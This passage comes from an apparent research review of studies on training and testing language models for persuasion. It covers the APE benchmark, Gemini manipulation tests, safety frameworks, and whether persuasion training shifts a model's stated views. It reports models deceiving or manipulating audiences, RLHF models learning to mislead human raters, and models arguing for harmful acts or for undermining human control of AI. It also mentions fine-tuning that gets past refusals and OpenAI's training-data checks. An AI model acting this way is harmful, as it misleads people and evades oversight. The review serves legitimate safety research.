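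This made the accuracy of the claims important. GPT-4o picked out 466,769 checkable claims from 668,823 messages, and a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each. Its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers on a set of 198 messages, but these all came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the agreement might be weaker for claims by other models.

Overall, 81% of the claims were accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate:

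| Comparison | Change in persuasive effect (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the reward model, against without | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Llama with fine-tuning, against without | +0.26 (not significant) | +4.89 |
| GPT-4o of March 2025, against August 2024 | +3.50 | −12.53 |
| Llama told to use made-up information, against told to use information | −0.73 (not significant) | −2.51 |

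The largest drop in the table came from OpenAI's further training of GPT-4o. Hackenburg and colleagues could not see what that training involved, so the drop is not evidence about training for persuasion in particular. Accuracy also fell when the newer GPT-4o was instructed to use facts, from 78% of claims to 62%. Because it made more than 25 claims per conversation instead of fewer than 10, its audience received more true claims as well as more false ones.

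The false claims do not seem to have caused the persuasion. Telling the large Llama model to make information up did not make it more persuasive, and after accounting for the total number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that inaccurate ones helped. More likely, a model made to produce many facts runs out of ones it can state reliably and starts getting them wrong.

Combining the most effective model, strategy and selection method increased the share of inaccurate claims. The researchers used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations it predicted would be most persuasive. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who had disagreed at the start. They contained 22.5 claims on average, of which 30.0% (about seven) were inaccurate. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16.0% (about one) were inaccurate.

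### Where the models' own answers could have moved

The reward model clearly increased persuasion, but it only selected replies and left the persuader's weights unchanged, so it could not have changed the model's own answers to ordinary questions. Fine-tuning could have changed those answers but barely increased persuasion. The study is therefore poorly suited to testing whether becoming more persuasive changes a model's position.

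Fine-tuning had a small effect on persuasion, but it raised the accuracy of the model's claims by almost 5 points, perhaps because some of the training conversations came from the stronger GPT-4o. It could also have shifted the model's politics. Hackenburg and colleagues balanced the issues politically, but they chose the training conversations for how well they persuaded people. If participants were easier to persuade of liberal positions than of conservative ones, or the reverse, the training set would contain more arguments for that side. The researchers do not report asking the models for their political opinions before and after fine-tuning.

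### Conspiracy theories first, then persuasion

Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, changed a model's weights in three stages and tested its persuasiveness after each. They started with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 that someone had already modified to refuse fewer requests. The stages were:

1. Fine-tuning on web pages that promote conspiracy theories. The model saw a page's title and learned to produce its text.
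2. Fine-tuning on arguments for various claims, from a dataset that Anthropic had collected to study persuasion.
3. Preference training on pairs of arguments for the same claim, one of which had moved readers' opinions more than the other.

Even the modified model refused an instruction to make text more persuasive, so the first stage trained it on conspiracy pages, which stopped the refusals.

The third stage used identity preference optimization (IPO), a relative of the DPO method that Arnesen and colleagues adapted for debate. For a prompt *x*, a more persuasive argument *y_w* and a less persuasive one *y_l*, training minimizes

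loss = [log(π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)) − log(π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)) − 1/(2τ)]²

As in DPO, π_θ is the model in training and π_ref is a frozen copy from before this stage. The difference between the two logarithms measures how far training has moved the model toward the better argument. The loss is zero when that difference equals 1/(2τ), where τ is a number the researchers choose. Standard DPO has no such stopping point. One value the researchers tried was τ = 0.5, which gives a target of 1. At that target, the ratio of the model's probability of writing the better argument to its probability of writing the worse one is e (about 2.7) times what it was before this stage.

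In the United States, 835 people read short texts on ten issues, such as whether to enlarge the Supreme Court and whether to keep the penny. Each person read texts from a single source. The models tailored their texts to the reader's background and values, while a control group read only a one-sentence statement of each position. The average change in opinion was 0.056 scale points for the control group, 0.103 for the conspiracy-trained model, 0.178 after the second stage (persuasive fine-tuning) and 0.185 after the third (preference training). Persuasive fine-tuning had a modest but significant effect (0.30 standard deviations), and preference training had no detectable further effect.

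The two studies started from very different models, which may help explain why this result seems to contradict the one for fine-tuning in the British experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues fine-tuned a model that could already hold a persuasive conversation, whereas Dalmiere and colleagues fine-tuned one that had just learned to imitate conspiracy websites. Part of the gain in the second study may have come from relearning how to write a normal argument. Dalmiere and colleagues did not test a model with persuasive training alone on readers, so they could not separate this effect from that of learning to persuade.

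Their negative result for preference training is also weak evidence. The preference pairs came from the same dataset as the second stage, so they offered little new to learn. The learning rate was at least ten times lower than in the second stage, so the training may have changed the model very little. GPT-4, given the same personal information and prompted to persuade, did no better than the one-sentence statement. This contrasts with the 6.1-point effect of GPT-4o's written messages in the UK and suggests that this test was not very sensitive.

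The first stage could easily have changed what the model says when someone asks for its view. That stage trained the model to produce a conspiracy page when instructed to write its opinion and to be "helpful, truthful and honest", so it learned to present conspiracy theories as its honest opinion.

To choose their training settings, Dalmiere and colleagues sent the conspiracy-trained model 26 messages under an ordinary helpful-assistant prompt. Some were direct questions about conspiracy theories, such as who created COVID-19 and whether aliens control people's thoughts. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, graded the replies only as coherent or gibberish, with instructions to ignore whether they were true, so the researchers didn't measure how many replies endorsed a conspiracy theory.

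Dalmiere and colleagues sent the same questions to the two later versions, but with an instruction to rewrite the input more persuasively, so those replies would not have been direct answers. They never measured the model's biases, so their experiment cannot support their suggestion that persuasiveness is independent of a model's ideological biases.

### Reinforcement learning against a simulated audience

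Experiments on people are too slow and expensive for reinforcement learning, which needs feedback on thousands of attempts. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) used a second language model as the audience instead. They based their setup on Bayesian persuasion, an economic theory of how a sender can influence a receiver who knows the sender's motives and draws correct conclusions from the evidence.

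Suppose a shopper believes that 30 of a used-car dealer's 100 cars are sound, and will buy a car only if it has at least a 50% chance of being sound. Without further information, the shopper buys nothing. If the dealer reports each car's true condition, the dealer can sell 30 cars. But if the dealer commits in advance to an inspection that passes all 30 sound cars and 30 of the 70 bad ones, and tells the shopper so, a car that passes has a 50% chance of being sound, and the dealer can sell 60.

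The shopper's beliefs still have to average out to the starting belief. In symbols, if μ₀ is the belief before the message and μ the belief after it, then

E[μ] = μ₀

In the example, the shopper ends up with a belief of 0.5 for 60% of cars and 0 for the other 40%, so the average belief is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The dealer gains by revealing part of the truth, without misleading the shopper about the odds.

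In the experiments, the sender was Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters, and it argued for claims taken from debate websites and earlier persuasion studies. The receiver was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which stayed fixed and rated its support for the claim from 1 to 7. The sender's reward was how much better the receiver's final position was for the sender than the position expected without a message. Cheng and You trained the sender with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO. They then tested it on the original receiver and on two others, with these average gains in support after three rounds of messages:

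| Receiver | Before training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Training made the sender more persuasive to all three receivers, so the sender had not just learned one receiver's weaknesses. But the choice of receiver mattered much more than training. Even before training, the sender shifted Mistral's opinion about six times as far as Llama's. With a single message, training raised the gain against Llama only from −0.01 to 0.03 on a seven-point scale.

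It is unknown whether the trained sender would persuade people. The 45 people Cheng and You recruited only judged whether a receiver's changes of opinion looked reasonable, and the messages in those conversations came from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model without this training. The judges found the direction of the change reasonable 77% to 85% of the time, depending on the round.

The experiments also have no equivalent of the theory's inspection rule, which keeps the car dealer honest because the dealer has to follow it and the shopper knows what it is. The language model can write anything, and the receiver cannot look anything up. The reward does not depend on whether a claim is true, so an invented statistic gets the same reward as a real one if it wins the same support.

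One published example concerns the true claim that ice melts when it gets warm enough. The untrained sender gave a short, correct explanation, and the receiver stayed neutral. After PPO training, the sender wrote a much longer explanation, and the receiver moved toward agreement. The longer message correctly put the melting point at about 0°C, but it also falsely claimed that the melting point gradually rises as the ice gets warmer, and the receiver did not notice the mistake.

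Cheng and You also had the sender think about its current opinion on the issue and write it down before each argument. The prompt had already assigned it to argue for the claim and had it confirm this. They could easily have compared these statements before and after training, but the results they report concern the receiver's opinions and the sender's arguments. Such a comparison would still not have measured the model's position outside the debate, because the model had just confirmed that it would defend the claim.

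Unlike the debaters trained by self-play, this sender always argued for the claim it was given. If this training affected ordinary conversation, it could plausibly make the model more inclined to agree with whatever claim a user mentions. Researchers could test this by asking the model about each claim and its opposite, in new conversations, before and after training.

### Competing for customers, voters and clicks

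El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, optimized models to win over simulated audiences in three competitive settings. Success and misconduct rose together:

| Setting | Gain | Change in behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Selling products | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Election campaigns | 4.9% more of the vote | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more promotion of harmful behavior |

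The 188.6% increase is relative to the starting level, so it does not measure how common disinformation became. If 1 post in 100 contained disinformation at first, about 3 in 100 would contain it afterward. The audiences were also simulated, and real customers or voters may be better or worse at punishing deception.

The misconduct appeared even though the models were explicitly told to stay truthful. Kenton and colleagues saw the same thing in debate training, where a critic told to be honest learned to bluff because training rewarded bluffing. Learning to ignore such an instruction might make a model less truthful elsewhere too, but El and Zou measured misrepresentation only in the sales pitches, campaign messages and posts, where the models had something to gain.

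Training can have a similar effect when nobody intends to build a persuader. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's approval. People had only a few minutes per item to judge whether a model's answers to reading questions and programming problems were correct. After the training, the model convinced them more often without being correct more often. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems.

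In that study the model chose which answer to give, so its accuracy can be compared with proposal accuracy in a debate. Kenton and colleagues later found a similar result when they trained a proposer without a critic, as approval kept rising while correctness did not.

### Why a false claim is not a direct answer

A false claim alone doesn't show whether a model believes it or is lying. Suppose a model's argument for rent control includes the claim that rents in some city fell by 40%, when they fell by 4%. The model may have learned the wrong figure and would give it to anyone who asked. Or it may reliably answer 4% in a neutral conversation and give 40% only when it is trying to persuade someone. A fact-checker would count one inaccurate claim in either case.

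Selecting among drafts makes the inference even less reliable. Suppose 5% of the model's draft replies contain the false 40% figure, and the reward model always ranks those drafts highest. With 12 drafts, the chance that at least one contains the figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%. Participants would then see it in almost half of the conversations, even though the model might never give it in answer to a plain question.

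Instructions can have the same effect. When Hackenburg and colleagues told Llama to use made-up information, the additional false claims showed that it could follow the instruction, but not how it would answer without that instruction. The ice example is less clear-cut because nobody told that sender to make anything up, and its message contained both the correct melting point and a false statement about it. Only asking the trained model directly could show which of the two it would repeat.

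The accuracy of a model's claims also doesn't show its position on the issue. A model can defend rent control using only true statistics and still advise against it when a user asks which policy is better. The fine-tuned Llama models made more accurate claims than the originals, but that doesn't show whether their answers on the 707 issues had changed.

Researchers could use existing data to test properly whether the training changed the model's own answers. They could turn each false claim from the fine-tuned model's conversations into a neutral question and put it several times to both the original and the fine-tuned model, as Ren and colleagues did in their honesty benchmark. If both models answer correctly, the false claim came from the persuasion task. If both repeat the error, it predates the training. If only the fine-tuned model repeats it, the training probably changed the model's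 own answer.

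## Persuasion tests of frontier models

AI companies and outside researchers also test how persuasive general-purpose models are. They take a model that the public already uses, or soon will, and tell it to persuade someone, without training it to persuade.

A persuasion test can measure a model's capability, meaning how far it moves an audience when it tries, and its willingness, meaning whether it tries when told to. Both differ from the model's stated view, which is the answer it gives when asked directly for its opinion. A model might write a strong case for a flat tax, refuse to write one for joining a terrorist group, and decline to say which tax system it prefers.

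### Tests with people and tests with models

*It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025) sorts earlier tests by who judges them. In OpenAI's ChangeMyView test and in a study by Anthropic, one group of people supplies the prompts and another judges how persuasive the results are. This costs less than live conversations, but the model can't adapt its case to the person it is trying to persuade, an ability Kowal and colleagues consider crucial. In the British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, personalization added less than half a point, which suggests that the loss is small.

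Two other OpenAI tests need no human participants. In MakeMePay, one model tries to get another to donate money. In MakeMeSay, one model tries to get another to say a secret codeword. The first model may not say the codeword, and it loses if the other model guesses the word or hasn't said it after 15 turns.

Elon Musk's company xAI used MakeMeSay to test Grok 4.20 for manipulation. According to the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), the model won 8% of its games against a version of the smaller Grok 3 Mini, compared with 13% for the earlier Grok 4. xAI concludes that Grok 4.20 poses little risk from advanced persuasion, because it does poorly on a particularly simple test. But a model that is bad at steering a smaller one toward a word could still be good at changing a voter's mind with facts, which was the most effective strategy in the British experiments.

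### Persuasion in safety frameworks

Large AI companies publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. In 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework and Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own.

The beta version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework graded four risks from "low" to "critical": persuasion, cybersecurity, model autonomy and weapons of mass destruction. In April 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) cut the list to three categories and left persuasion out. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that the company would no longer specifically evaluate models for persuasion, although its recent models had already reached "medium" risk.

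In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it will instead rely on its written rules for how models should behave, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, a policy research institute, told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators. OpenAI's measures may well limit harm, but they don't test how persuasive a new model is.

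Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes settings, to a degree that could reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still calls the threshold exploratory, and adds a lower warning tier for weapons and for AI research and misalignment, but not for manipulation.

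No ethical experiment can show severe harm directly, so Google DeepMind has to infer the risk from small changes in opinion and behavior.

### Gemini 3 Pro and the flashcards

Google DeepMind's first published test against this threshold, described in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), involved 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked with a Gemini model that had instructions to persuade them of a position and a list of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments for or against the position. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, and could then donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

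Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both did better than the flashcards on most measures. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant, and neither came near the level that would trigger a closer review. But Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, even in simulated conversations where its only instruction was to help the user decide.

Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) object in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the study had too few participants to compare Gemini 2.5 Pro with Gemini 3 Pro. They point out that one measure, the odds of people switching sides, more than doubled from the earlier model to the later one.

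An invented example shows how a doubling of the odds can fail to reach statistical significance. Suppose 100 people who start out opposed talk with each model, and 10 switch sides with the older model and 18 with the newer one. The odds of switching have about doubled, from 10/90 to 18/82. Yet if the two models were equally persuasive, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. The researchers could rule out neither chance nor a real improvement. Kowal and colleagues think an improvement is more likely, which is reasonable but rests on very noisy data.

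A much larger study followed in March 2026. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided a hypothetical sum between two investment funds, or chose between two dietary supplements. The researchers assigned them to one of three groups:

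- The first group talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use specific manipulative tactics.
- The second group talked with a model that had the same kind of goal but no instruction to manipulate. It also had instructions not to deceive the participant or invent misinformation.
- The third group read cards that favored one option.

The cards were slanted too, so the study measures what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. To test whether participants would act on their new opinions, the researchers also offered them a chance to give up part of a bonus, for example to donate to a campaign or try the supplement.

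On policy questions, both versions of the model strengthened people's existing leanings more than the cards did and got more people to sign a petition, but they did not significantly increase donations. In the finance task, both versions persuaded more people than the cards did and led more of them to stake bonus money on their chosen investments. In health, however, the model without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening people's preferences, while the model with those instructions was better at making people switch. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons, so a test in one country may not predict results in another well.

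Akbulut and colleagues had another model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, appeals to guilt and false urgency. At least one appeared in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model was told to manipulate and in 8.8% when it was not, but it was about equally persuasive on policy either way. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore not a reliable way to estimate how many people a model will persuade.

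The larger study compared Gemini 3 Pro only with the cards, so it does not settle the dispute about Gemini 2.5 Pro. It also excluded dangerous subjects. King (2026) explains in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that Google DeepMind tests topics such as terrorism and child safety separately.

### Whether a model will try

Researchers can't ethically find out how many people a model would recruit to a terrorist group. Kowal and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI or at universities, therefore ask only whether the model tries. Their Attempt to Persuade Eval (APE) works as follows:

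1. GPT-4o plays a user who disagrees with a statement. The researchers set this user's belief in the statement at a random level between 0 and 20 out of 100.
2. The tested model has instructions to convince the user, "as if your life depends on it", and writes a reply.
3. A second copy of GPT-4o reads the reply and decides whether it attempts to persuade. A smaller model checks whether it is a refusal.
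4. The conversation continues for three rounds. The main results use the first.

The simulated user only keeps the conversation going, and its final opinion does not count. This avoids a weakness of MakeMeSay and the simulated audiences in the previous section, which rely on the assumption that a language model changes its mind the way a person does.

The test has 600 statements, 100 in each of six categories: harmless facts, harmless opinions, controversial issues, conspiracy theories, undermining human control of AI, and acts that nearly everyone considers wrong. The last category covers physical violence, human trafficking, mass murder, sexual assault of minors, and torture.

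Every model argued for the harmless facts and opinions. On controversial issues and on undermining human control, only Claude 3.5 Haiku and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini refused some of the requests. These three and the small Llama 3.1 also refused to argue for certain conspiracy theories. The models differed most on the harmful acts:

| Model | Attempts to persuade on harmful acts |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | nearly 100% |
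| GPT-4o | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 35% |
| Claude 4 Opus | about 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, low reasoning setting | about 90% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, high reasoning setting | about 25% |
| GPT-5.1 | about 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 0% |

The last four rows come from the February 2026 follow-up. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 also refused 15–20% of requests about conspiracy theories and human control, which earlier models from the same companies had almost never done. These results show a company can nearly eliminate the behavior. The follow-up's main finding, that Gemini 3 Pro complies with almost any request, applies to the low reasoning setting. Shortening the prompt also had some effect. Without the lines about a research study and the model's life depending on it, Gemini 3 Pro attempted persuasion on 75% of the harmful statements.

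When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help carry out the same 100 harmful acts, it refused every time, but it tried to persuade someone else to commit 59 of them. Its safety training seems to have covered requests for help much better than requests for persuasion.

This gap might also explain a disagreement about Gemini 3 Pro. Outside testers gave an earlier version about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy, and Google DeepMind reports that few of the replies were overtly harmful. If most of those prompts asked for information or help, the model could have passed that test and still failed APE.

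The figures depend partly on what counts as an attempt. In a separate comparison, five models graded the same GPT-4o conversations about harmful acts and found attempt rates from 56% to 65%. Three researchers also labelled a sample of replies by hand, after leaving out the obvious refusals. GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time overall and 77% of the time on harmful acts. But it could not judge how hard a model was trying. When Kowal and colleagues told models to persuade with a particular intensity from 0 to 100, GPT-4o identified the right level only 2% of the time. The attempt rates therefore don't distinguish weak attempts from strong ones.

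A model's willingness can also change quickly between versions. The May 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro argued for extreme acts very often. Kowal and colleagues reported this to Google, and the next version did so about 50 percentage points less often for physical violence and sexual assault of minors, but Gemini 3 Pro reversed the improvement. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* include one for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026, and that model may not behave like either predecessor.

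### Arguing for both sides of a question

APE also provides evidence that a model's willingness to argue for a view is a poor guide to whether it would state that view if asked. Its 100 controversial statements form 50 opposing pairs, such as "life begins at conception" and "life begins at birth". GPT-4o attempted persuasion on nearly all of the statements, so it argued for both sides of most pairs, even though it cannot hold both views.

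A refusal also doesn't show whether a model considers a claim false. A model may refuse to promote a conspiracy theory because it considers the theory false, or because its developer trained it to avoid the subject. It could also refuse to argue for a claim that it would confirm if asked directly.

The documents for Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3 Pro do not report the models' stated views on the topics of their persuasion tests. Grok had no view to report because its test involved a codeword, which is not a claim anyone can agree or disagree with.

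xAI did ask Grok direct questions for other purposes. On a modified version of the MASK honesty test by Ren and colleagues, Grok 4.20 contradicted its own neutral answers under pressure in 27% of cases, compared with 43% for Grok 4. Another test looked for sycophancy. The researchers took an ordinary question, such as what Grok thinks of UFO sightings, and added a remark that the user does or does not believe in aliens. Grok 4.20's answers differed substantially in 35% of these pairs, so even a direct question may not produce a stable view if it reveals what the user thinks.

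The Gemini 3 Pro tests offered a better opportunity to measure which side a model favors when it has no instructions to favor either. In some simulated conversations, the model only had to help a user decide, and it might well have recommended one option. Google DeepMind used these conversations to count manipulative techniques, but someone could go back to them and record which side the model favored.

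This would also work for the larger study's policy questions, but not for its finance and health tasks. Akbulut and colleagues invented the funds and supplements, so Gemini 3 Pro could not have had an opinion about them before it read the materials.

### One model, tested once

Even if developers did report stated views, testing a released model once could not show what persuasion training does, because that requires a comparison with the same model before the training. Comparing two releases doesn't solve the problem, because they can differ in other ways too. Grok 4.20 won fewer MakeMeSay games than Grok 4 and was more honest on MASK. These results don't establish that persuasiveness and dishonesty go together, because xAI changed many things between the two models and thinks the gain in honesty may come from Grok 4.20 being better at following instructions.

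One experiment by Kowal and colleagues does compare a model before and after a known change. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on harmful requests paired with compliant answers, using a method that gets past OpenAI's checks on training data, and ran APE on both versions:

| Harmful act | Attempts by the original GPT-4o | Attempts after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Physical violence | 83% | 100% |
| Human trafficking | 67% | 100% |
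| Mass murder | 48% | 93% |
| Sexual assault of minors | 54% | 99% |
| Torture | 91% | 100% |

The original model averaged 69% here, somewhat higher than the 59% in the main results, but fine-tuning had a much larger effect than that difference. A modest amount of additional training removed almost all of GPT-4o's remaining reluctance. However, the training taught the model to comply with requests, not how to persuade. The researchers also compared the model's attempts rather than its opinions, so the fine-tuned model might still condemn every one of these acts if asked about them.

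Customers can fine-tune some commercial models, so a company's tests of the version it releases may not apply to the version that people end up talking to. Fortune reported that when OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, criticized it for no longer requiring safety tests of fine-tuned models.

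## Studies that asked the model for its own position

Some researchers have asked models directly for their positions. What the answers can show depends on when the researchers asked. An answer given before a debate shows the model's starting position. An answer given after a debate, in the same conversation, may only reflect the text the model has just read and written. Comparing answers from a new conversation after training with earlier answers can show what the training changed.

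### Before the debate

Most debate experiments use questions with an answer key and treat the debater with the correct answer as the honest one. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* objects that lying also requires the speaker to believe that the claim is false. A debater that believes the wrong answer might defend it as well as its opponent defends the right one, and debate would then no longer favor the truth as it is supposed to. The researchers therefore measured four models' positions on moral and opinion questions, which have no answer key, before any debate.

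The researchers started with 300 questions. One asked whether a scientist should keep working on an invention after realizing that the military will probably use it for mass destruction. They told each model to take a clear stance in at most 50 words and not to give a neutral answer. Each model answered every question five times, and the researchers took its most common answer as its position. They then reworded the questions and dropped any that at least one model answered inconsistently, which left 145.

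One inconsistent model was enough to remove a question for all four, so more than half of the questions could be lost without any model being very unstable. If inconsistencies were independent across models, each model would have been inconsistent on only about 17% of the questions, since 0.83⁴ is roughly 145/300, the share that remained.

To measure how much a model's answers varied when the wording stayed the same, the researchers used entropy:

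H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of answers in category *i*, and the categories are the two stances and a refusal to choose. H is 0 when all the answers agree and about 1.10 when they are split evenly among the three categories. The researchers calculated H from six answers per question. One dissenting answer in six gives an H of 0.45, which was GPT-4o's highest on any question. Its average was 0.0124, which one dissenting answer on each of four of the 145 questions would give. Its positions were therefore very stable, at least on the questions kept after the rewording.

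The models then debated, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as judge. Before some debates, a model read a description of the judge, which the researchers had written to conflict with the model's earlier answer, and then chose its side. One judge was described as vindictive and inclined toward vigilante justice. The models often switched to the side this judge would presumably prefer, but they rarely switched without a description. The side a model chooses to argue may therefore be a good guide to its direct answer only when the model knows little about the judge. The same caution applies to proposal accuracy, because a proposer also chooses its answer with a judge in mind.

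The order of speaking also mattered when the debaters took turns. Each pairing of models produced 290 of these debates, so the second speaker would have won about 145 if order made no difference. In every pairing but one, the second speaker won significantly more.

All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own positions. In the debates where the two sides took turns, Claude Sonnet 4 had an overall Elo rating of 6.0, compared with 107.6 for OpenAI's o3. But when each argued for its own positions, their ratings were nearly equal.

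Yet arguments against a model's own position seemed to be of higher quality. GPT-5 compared pairs of arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides of a question. It more often preferred the argument against that model's position for clarity, relevance and use of evidence (p < 0.0001 for each). However, it chose that argument as the less aggressive of the two only 46.38% of the time.

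The researchers suggest that arguing against its own belief may lead a model to write more elaborate text, as lying sometimes does in people, but this doesn't explain why the better arguments lost. A simpler explanation is that the judge already favored one side of many questions. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, it chose the same side of a question 84.5% of the time on average, whichever models were debating. The debaters also shared many priorities, such as putting the law ahead of a promise. If the judge shared them too, a model arguing for its own position was usually arguing for the side the judge already favored. The researchers didn't measure the judge's positions, so they can't rule this out.

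These debaters had no debate training, and the researchers did not ask for their positions again afterward. The experiment therefore can't show whether debating changes a model's position, but a study that tests this could use the same method for its initial measurement.

### After arguing, in the same conversation

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, did ask twice. They chose moral dilemmas and borderline safety requests on which two models disagreed, had the models debate them, and then repeated the original question. They also tested what each model would do in the situation, and had another model classify the action by the side it favored. These are the shares of cases in which the model changed sides:

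| Model | Stated answer | Action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 40.6% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 23.9% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 40.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 17.8% |

Some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency, since a model may answer the same question differently even without a debate in between. Each model also had instructions to defend its own view against an opponent who disagreed, so the changes show how models respond to opposing arguments rather than how defending an assigned side affects them.

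Models changed their answers even without an opponent. After reading long political texts, Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of political questions. Geng and colleagues removed the sentences most closely related to each question, but this did not consistently reduce the shift, so the general slant of a text may matter as much as its specific arguments.

An experiment with GPT-4o comes closer to assigned debate. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had the model write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about the normal distribution. They then told it to ignore the essay and give its true perceptions of Putin on four seven-point scales. In the first study, with 50 essays of each kind, the average rating was 1.04 standard deviations above the overall mean after a favorable essay and 1.03 below it after a critical one. After the control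 essay, it was almost exactly at the mean.

The second study, with 900 essays, varied whether GPT-4o had a choice. Some prompts ordered it to write a particular essay, while others said it could choose freely but that one kind would be more useful. Compared with the control essays, praising Putin under orders raised the rating by 0.95 standard deviations, and praising him by supposed choice raised it by 1.24. Critical essays lowered it by 0.81 under orders and by 1.09 by supposed choice. The supposed choice made the effect about a third larger. Psychologists explain this pattern in people by a drive to keep attitudes consistent with actions, and Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o shows something analogous.

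Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, challenged this interpretation. They repeated the first study three times and, in some conditions, supplied the essay in the user's message instead of having GPT-4o write it. The ratings still shifted toward the essay's position. This is strong evidence that the model's answer can change even when the model did not write the essay. It does not explain the effect of choice, which Cummins and colleagues did not test, although they pointed out that small changes in wording can greatly change a model's output. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Cummins et al*, responded that they had only said GPT-4o mimics human dissonance, and offered new data against the challenge.

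For the effects of training, it matters little which side is right, because neither experiment changed the model's weights. A model's answer depends on both its weights and the text in front of it. Write p_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*) for the probability that a model with weights θ gives answer *y* to question *x* after earlier text *c*, and ∅ for no earlier text. Then:

- A debate or essay changes p_θ(*y* | *x*, ∅) to p_θ(*y* | *x*, *c*).
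- Training changes p_θ₀(*y* | *x*, ∅) to p_θ₁(*y* | *x*, ∅), where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after.

In the first case, starting a new conversation removes *c* and restores the original probabilities. The effect could last only if something carried the text forward, such as a memory feature that saves earlier chats, or if a developer later trained the model on the conversation. Geng and colleagues measured the changes immediately and did not determine how long they last.

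These results suggest that if researchers ask a trained debater for its view right after a debate, the transcript alone could change its answer considerably, and the researchers might mistake that change for an effect of training.

### After training on persuasive arguments

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, changed a model's weights to test whether training on harmless persuasion would make it try to persuade people without being asked. They started with Anthropic's collection of 1,294 persuasive arguments for 56 claims on subjects that are not strongly polarized. They removed the 280 deceptive arguments and trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on the remaining 1,014. In each example, the user's message was the claim and the model's reply was an argument for it.

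The test was a version of APE, the benchmark by Kowal and colleagues, without the instruction to persuade. A simulated user doubted a claim, and another model judged whether the reply tried to persuade the user that it was true. Here are the attempt rates for the first reply:

| Kind of claim | Original model | After training on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless opinions | 59% | 72% |
| Controversial issues | 78% | 77% |
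| Conspiracy theories | 23% | 59% |
| Undermining human control of AI | 25% | 33% |
| Harmful acts | 0% | 4% |

The attempt rate for harmless facts also rose, from 91%. The large increase for conspiracy theories is hard to attribute to chance. The last row is much weaker evidence because each category had 100 statements, so 4% is only four attempts. If the two models were equally likely to make such attempts, all four would come from the same model one time in eight.

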